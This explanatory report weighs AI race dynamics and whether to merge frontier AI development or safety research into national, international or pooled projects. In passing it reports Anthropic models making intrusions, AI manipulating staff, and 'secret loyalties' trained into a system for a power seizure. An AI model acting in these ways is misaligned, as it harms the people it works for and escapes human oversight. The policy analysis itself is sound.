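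The leader also has to estimate its lead. If the lead is equally likely to be two, four or six months, and the leader wins ties, planning for four months raises the risk in the first kind of world from 14% to 19%.

Automated research might make the choice easier. If AI systems do the safety work twice as fast, six months of work takes three and fits inside the lead. But if similar systems also double the rival's pace, the lead shrinks to two months and the leader still doesn't have enough time.

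OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is an example of a leading developer giving up time for safety. By mid-November, its newest model ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have ranked first without the pause, but it evidently remained competitive.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A leader needs less of a lead if its rivals are willing to help it. In its charter, first published in 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

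OpenAI later cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as one of the ways it had tried to structure itself so that its incentives aligned with a good outcome.

The promise's current status is unclear. OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026 that left it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the original clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website that June. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked it.

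In the race model, keeping such a promise would reduce enmity towards a trusted rival to zero and take one team out of the race. If one of five teams withdraws when µ = 2, enmity is 1 and all teams have full information, the risk falls from 67% to 61%. The benefit is fairly small because four teams are still racing. It would be much larger if one of only two teams withdrew, since the other would have nobody to race against.

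The wording also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, because OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values, takes safety seriously and has good enough odds of building AGI. It may find reasons to say no, especially if stepping aside would cost its investors a lot of money. It is also unclear what OpenAI should do if two or three rivals meet the conditions at once. A promise to assist the leading project makes most sense when one project has a clear and lasting lead, but in October 2026 OpenAI itself shared first place on Epoch's index, and a few weeks later Anthropic was ahead.

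### If no developer gets a decisive lead

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for spreading power instead of trusting one project with it. He wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. Euronews quotes him as saying that the only solution is to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

This is mainly a view about what should happen, and it comes from the head of a company that sells the technology. But as a forecast, it fits the public data reasonably well. Several companies are close to the lead and overtake one another every few months, and open-weight models follow behind them. If that continues, safety will be closer to a weakest-link problem than a single best effort problem.

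The leader would still matter for a time. GLM-5.3's cybersecurity score in October 2026 was between those of GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. So for roughly half a year, a few companies could decide who had access to hacking ability at that level and whether defenders got it first. After that, anyone with enough computing power could run a comparable model, and none of those companies could withdraw it.

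## Should AI development or safety research be merged into one project?

As long as several developers are close to the lead, none of them can make AI safe for everyone just by being careful. Governments could change this by setting up a centralised project, meaning one organisation that takes over the work of several. Some people who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" want to merge frontier development, so that one project builds the most capable systems in a country or in the world. Others want to pool only the safety research and let companies keep building their own models.

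| | National AGI project | International AGI project | Pooled safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | One government | Member states, perhaps with companies | Governments, companies and researchers together |
| What it owns | The country's most capable models and the chips to train them | Models that it builds, buys or licenses | Computing power and research results |
| Who can still build frontier AI | Foreign developers | Developers in countries outside it | Everyone |

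Merging safety research could produce a better alignment method, but it can't make a careless developer use it. Merging AI development removes careless rivals, at least within participating countries, but the merged project still has to find a method that works.

### A national AGI project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or surpass people in every kind of thinking (The Washington Times, 2024).

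The Commission's proposed Manhattan Project-style AI initiative was not clearly a merger. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *questions unasked and unanswered* quotes the steps the Commission wanted from Congress, including funding multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and giving AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of the queue with American suppliers. Both steps would help several companies at once. Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but offered no investment strategy.

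Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 report on safety features describes a merger in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this would be wise and considers only how to make it less dangerous. The government might not need to buy any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can require firms to accept defence contracts and control how scarce materials are distributed. If the project received all the chips needed for frontier training, nobody else in the country could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this in practice without Congress or the courts.

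In this design, the president could order an immediate halt to training. A board of civilian experts, with powers granted by Congress, would approve or refuse each large training run and each important use of a model inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members roughly as the government chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The AGI board would judge only technical safety, while other officials would decide how to use the systems in dealings with foreign countries.

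A merger of American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, partly because they are cheap and perform almost as well as the best models. It also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American project that sold less access to its systems might slow its Chinese rivals. But restricting access would also give American businesses another reason to use Chinese models.

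### An international AGI project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the 2023 paper that proposed the Safety Project, also describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced systems and give its members access to them. Countries might accept strict regulation in return for membership. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own could also make countries less afraid of falling behind in a race.

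The Collaborative might work through existing companies instead of replacing them, so it would not have to be a full merger. Its main difficulty is that the systems most useful for defence are probably also the most dangerous to share. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. But an excluded state could be the rival whose participation would do most to end the race.

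### Pooling only the safety research

The Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion experiment. According to the paper, governments concerned about AI risk, such as those of the US and UK, would probably start it together with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would broaden later so that more countries recognised and used the results. The project would publish its safety findings. To encourage countries to join, it could keep joint ownership of other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply to member states.

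A merged safety research project would not own the most advanced models. Leading developers would have to agree to grant access, and they might refuse, because outside researchers could copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. The project could reduce this risk by limiting what each researcher sees. Some work needs less access: researchers can develop tests through the same interface that paying customers use, and those who study a model's internal workings may be able to use older models. But studying older models doesn't help with dangers that appear only in the newest systems, where a pooled effort might be most valuable.

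The project could also draw safety experts away from the companies that most need them. Researchers might hold posts at both, which would keep some expertise close to the companies' systems. The paper leaves open whether a Safety Project would be the most effective way to make technical progress.

### The case for merging development

Competition weakens safety promises. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Anthropic's safety policy, which at the time allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project would have no domestic rival, so it could set and keep one standard for when to stop.

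Hastings-Woodhouse describes a process in which any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would go through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. Toyota uses a similar rule in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

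The project would also have scheduled checkpoints, for example before training starts and before staff start using a new model in their own research. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The board could approve it only by a large majority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, and so expects the project would have to pause.

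Competing companies could adopt the same procedures, but each would need to know that the others would stop too. If four developers each had an 80% chance of pausing when they should, and decided independently, all four would pause only 41% of the time. A merged project with the same judgement would pause 80% of the time. Regulation could close much of this gap, but good regulation is hard to write for such a new technology.

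A merger would also pool computing power and talent, which could make expensive safety experiments possible. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) how a merger might even make a race less intense. If the combined project moved faster, it would gain a longer lead over China, so it could slow down later and still be ahead. This helps only if the project does slow down. Forethought warns that slowing down could be politically harder for a project whose stated purpose is to beat China, as it was in the Commission's proposal.

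Finally, a merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined state without government help. Suppose four developers each have a 15% chance of having a frontier model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 48%, so a single project would be safer even if its risk were three times as high as each company's.

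But attackers would try harder to steal from a merged project because it would be the only worthwhile target, and they might start earlier. A very large project could also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought considers the overall effect on theft unclear, but thinks a merger would do more to keep models from less skilled thieves than from China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive.

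### China's response, bureaucracy and lost scrutiny

Forethought's best guess is that merging US AI developers would make China speed up. The Chinese government might merge its own developers, perhaps faster than the US. It could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If both sides accelerated equally, the American lead would be no longer than before, and both countries would reach dangerous systems sooner.

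How much China could accelerate depends partly on computing power. China has much less than the US, so pooling what it has might not help much. Others think the US advantage could shrink. Chessen and Martell (*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025) observe that China is very good at building power stations and other infrastructure at huge scale, and planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They doubt that the US would be sure to win a race of that kind.

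Forethought also expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive than competing companies. This is less of a concern for safety, because if committees delay the next model by a year, alignment researchers have an extra year to work. But the delay is harmful if foreign rivals catch up in the meantime, or if the committees also delay safety research.

The loss of mutual scrutiny is more serious. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible and, as long as customers can tell the difference, to build safer products. A single project would lose these pressures. Forethought calls them "races to the top" and thinks they partly offset the pressure to cut corners.

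### One project, one set of assumptions

Scrutiny matters more for alignment than for most single best effort problems, because no public event like a Moon landing shows whether a project has succeeded. If a merged project wrongly concludes that its AI is aligned, there may be nobody else with the knowledge and motive to point out the mistake.

Suppose a project's safety method has a 20% chance of having a fatal flaw, and the project's reviewers find 60% of such flaws. The chance of an undetected flaw is then 8%. If an outside group with different assumptions also finds 60%, independently of the reviewers, the chance falls to about 3%. But a second internal team that shares the assumption behind the mistake may miss everything the reviewers missed, which would leave the chance at 8% however large that team is.

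One developer's failure can also help another. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to conduct a review, which found intrusions by its own models. A merged project would have had no competitor to prompt such a review, although a good internal auditor might have ordered one.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design includes several checks meant to substitute for a rival. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not be responsible for reducing it. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously before a panel. This would go further than many existing government channels, which only pass complaints upwards.

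These arrangements could catch many errors, especially those that junior staff have already noticed, but they are less useful against an assumption that almost everyone in the field shares. Also, the more of the available talent a project hires, the fewer qualified people remain outside to check its work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests filling the board from independent research groups and government testing bodies, because the project might already have absorbed most of the companies' employees.

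Most of the benefit of a second opinion could come from groups that have enough access to test frontier models but don't build them. Getting that benefit may not require more frontier developers, each of which could deploy an unsafe system by mistake.

### Concentrated power

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would have too much power. With no Western competitor, the project would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. Companies that compete for customers have to offer better models at lower prices, which spreads the technology. A single project would have less reason to sell its best models and could keep them for itself while everyone else used much weaker ones.

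A single project would probably also be closer to the government. A president can't closely supervise many AI companies, but could supervise one project. That would combine the most advanced AI with the government's existing powers and leave fewer independent institutions able to resist either.

At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Forethought is particularly worried about "secret loyalties", where someone secretly trains an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Such loyalties would be easier to hide in a project with few outside experts. If the army, the police and the civil service later relied on that system, the person or group it served could take power without persuading many people to help.

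A government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, requiring the project to publish what its systems can do, or forbidding it from lobbying and investing in the media. Forethought argues that any such rules would bind a monopoly only as long as the people in charge kept to them, whereas a company with competitors loses its customers if it stops serving them.

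Hastings-Woodhouse's report does not answer this objection, and says that concentration of power is largely outside its scope. Limiting the board to technical questions would keep the experts from running foreign policy, but the officials who did run it would be able to use the systems. The report therefore explains in fairly close detail how a merged project could avoid an accident, but has much less on how the public could prevent the project's misuse.

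### Forethought's verdict and the best replies

Forethought concludes that merging Western AGI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain about this and describes its analysis as a rough research note, but it says readers should not be confident that a merger would be good. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

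One reply is that power is already concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that one to ten people might control a superintelligence if a private company built it under current conditions. A government project would at least have some connection to voters and courts. But this comparison assumes one company gets far ahead. If several stay close together, merging them removes the check they now place on each other's power.

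Some people also think centralisation is inevitable, because training will become too expensive for several companies or because the leader will get too far ahead for others to catch up. Forethought is not convinced, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two developers. Governments could also stop a leader from getting too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

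The most important reply is that a merger could be worthwhile if the risk of misalignment is high enough. The Forethought researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, but say that many people put it higher. Suppose a merger would cut this risk by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 6%, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the misalignment risk starts at 10%, the merger cuts it by two percentage points but adds four points of dictatorship risk, so it does harm. If the misalignment risk starts at 40%, the merger cuts it by eight points, which is twice the added dictatorship risk, so it is worthwhile.

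Forethought doesn't expect a merger to reduce misalignment risk much, because it expects China to respond and thinks regulators could restrain Western companies. It acknowledges that it could be wrong about both. Someone who thinks that misalignment is very likely, that regulation will fail and that China can't keep up could therefore accept much of Forethought's analysis and still favour a merger.

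### Nuclear weapons, Apollo and the genome

The historical comparison people choose tends to determine what kind of project they imagine. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful mainly as a warning about placing enormous responsibility in one person's hands. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a released model usually comes later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

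Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model for a national AGI programme. They argue that secret, military development would make the public suspicious and push China towards a military race. Their proposed programme would be open and civilian, spread AI through the economy, and fund technical approaches that companies neglect. People use Apollo in almost the opposite way in arguments about single best efforts. The real Apollo programme shared its technology widely, but it also settled early on one way to reach the Moon.

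In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral calls the nuclear comparison counterproductive and offers the Human Genome Project as a different model. In that project, publicly funded laboratories in six countries sequenced most of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. They divided the work and, from 1996, aimed to publish new sequences within a day. A private company, Celera, began competing with them in 1998.

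The Human Genome Project is a good model for sharing results across borders, but sequencing was mostly an aggregate effort problem. Each laboratory could finish its own part, and the parts added up to a genome. Nobody knows how to divide alignment that way. Splitting up the work would better suit more routine AI safety tasks, such as building large collections of tests or recording incidents.

### Separate teams and shared results

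Several arrangements try to get the benefits of a merger without all the drawbacks. The simplest is to keep separate teams under one funder, as the Manhattan Project did. This gives the funder some protection if one team's idea is bad, but the teams may still share the funder's assumptions, and they may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them.

Forethought suggests a central project that would carry out only safety tests and the first and most expensive stage of training. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would give customers a choice of suppliers and limit what the central project could do alone. However, every company would build on the same base, so a flaw from the first stage could reach all their products.

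The companies could also stay separate but have to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. That would slow a race at its most dangerous point and let each developer keep its own methods. The central body could still make a mistake that affected everyone, but the companies and their staff would be well placed to notice it.

Competitors can share safety results without merging, which could help projects that are too small on their own reach the effort threshold. They could probably start with what they have least reason to hide, such as reports of accidents or tests found to be faulty.

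The opposite extreme is to divide the money into many small grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a £15 million fund launched in 2025, offered researchers up to £1 million each, so the fund could support at least 15 groups with different ideas. Grants of this size suit theoretical work and small experiments, but the groups would still depend on developers for access to frontier models.

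These arrangements can work together. A government could make many small grants for new ideas, pay for one large computing facility that all the groups share, and require developers to report accidents to one another. Experiments that need scale can have it without every researcher joining the same organisation.

### Halting development instead

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject merging projects to build superintelligence soon. They don't think anyone knows how to align superintelligence, so putting one project in charge would not make it safe. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop the development of more capable general AI until the danger has passed, which could take decades.

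The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several well-known models from 2025 exceeded the higher limit. Inspectors would also have to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better methods could produce dangerous systems with less computing power, the agreement would also restrict some research.

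The countries might allow a single, globally monitored project to proceed cautiously, but only after researchers had built a record of solving alignment problems over several years. The halt would give people time to find out whether one project can solve alignment.

A national project could not provide that time by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to keep an international agreement possible, and proposes a separate team, perhaps at an Energy Department laboratory, to develop ways of checking that countries comply.

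The agreement would require governments to track chips and question researchers, powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power much more than the agreement would. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. The agreement's success depends on nearly every country joining or giving in to pressure, which makes it at least as politically ambitious as a merger.

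### Where policy stood at the end of 2026

By late November 2026, the United States had not merged its AI developers. Its largest official programme resembling the Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is scientific discovery. The Energy Department is to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform where AI systems can help with research. Companies take part but keep their own models. In an opinion piece for Townhall, the policy adviser Joel Thayer puts the developers' contribution at $2.4 billion of computing power and urges the government to aim the mission at curing cancer.

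The main new proposals in 2026 were about slowing development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking developers to slow down enough for safety research to keep up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the first of the essay's three steps was to place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported versions of the idea.

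On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It could provide some of the outside scrutiny that a merger would remove, but it leaves each company free to decide how fast to develop AI.

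An agreement on speed might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. An existing law on cooperative research gives companies only partial protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay asked for a waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on their pace. By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

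They met a good deal of resistance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from competition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports the same worry among lawmakers and smaller technology firms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to meet the rules Amodei wants. Their point is similar to Forethought's, since an agreement among a few leading companies could concentrate power even without a merger.

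Joint safety work has better prospects than a joint slowdown. In 2014, antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks as long as they did not exchange sensitive business information such as prices or plans. A Mondaq article suggests this as a model for AI safety, though it may not cover agreements about when to release a model or how capable to make it. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and invited developers to bring him specific concerns.

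Some cooperation has begun without an exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need a waiver for these discussions.

Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption anyway. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese firms to extract data. Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Such an exemption would help rivals learn from one another's accidents, but it would not allow them to agree on a slower pace.
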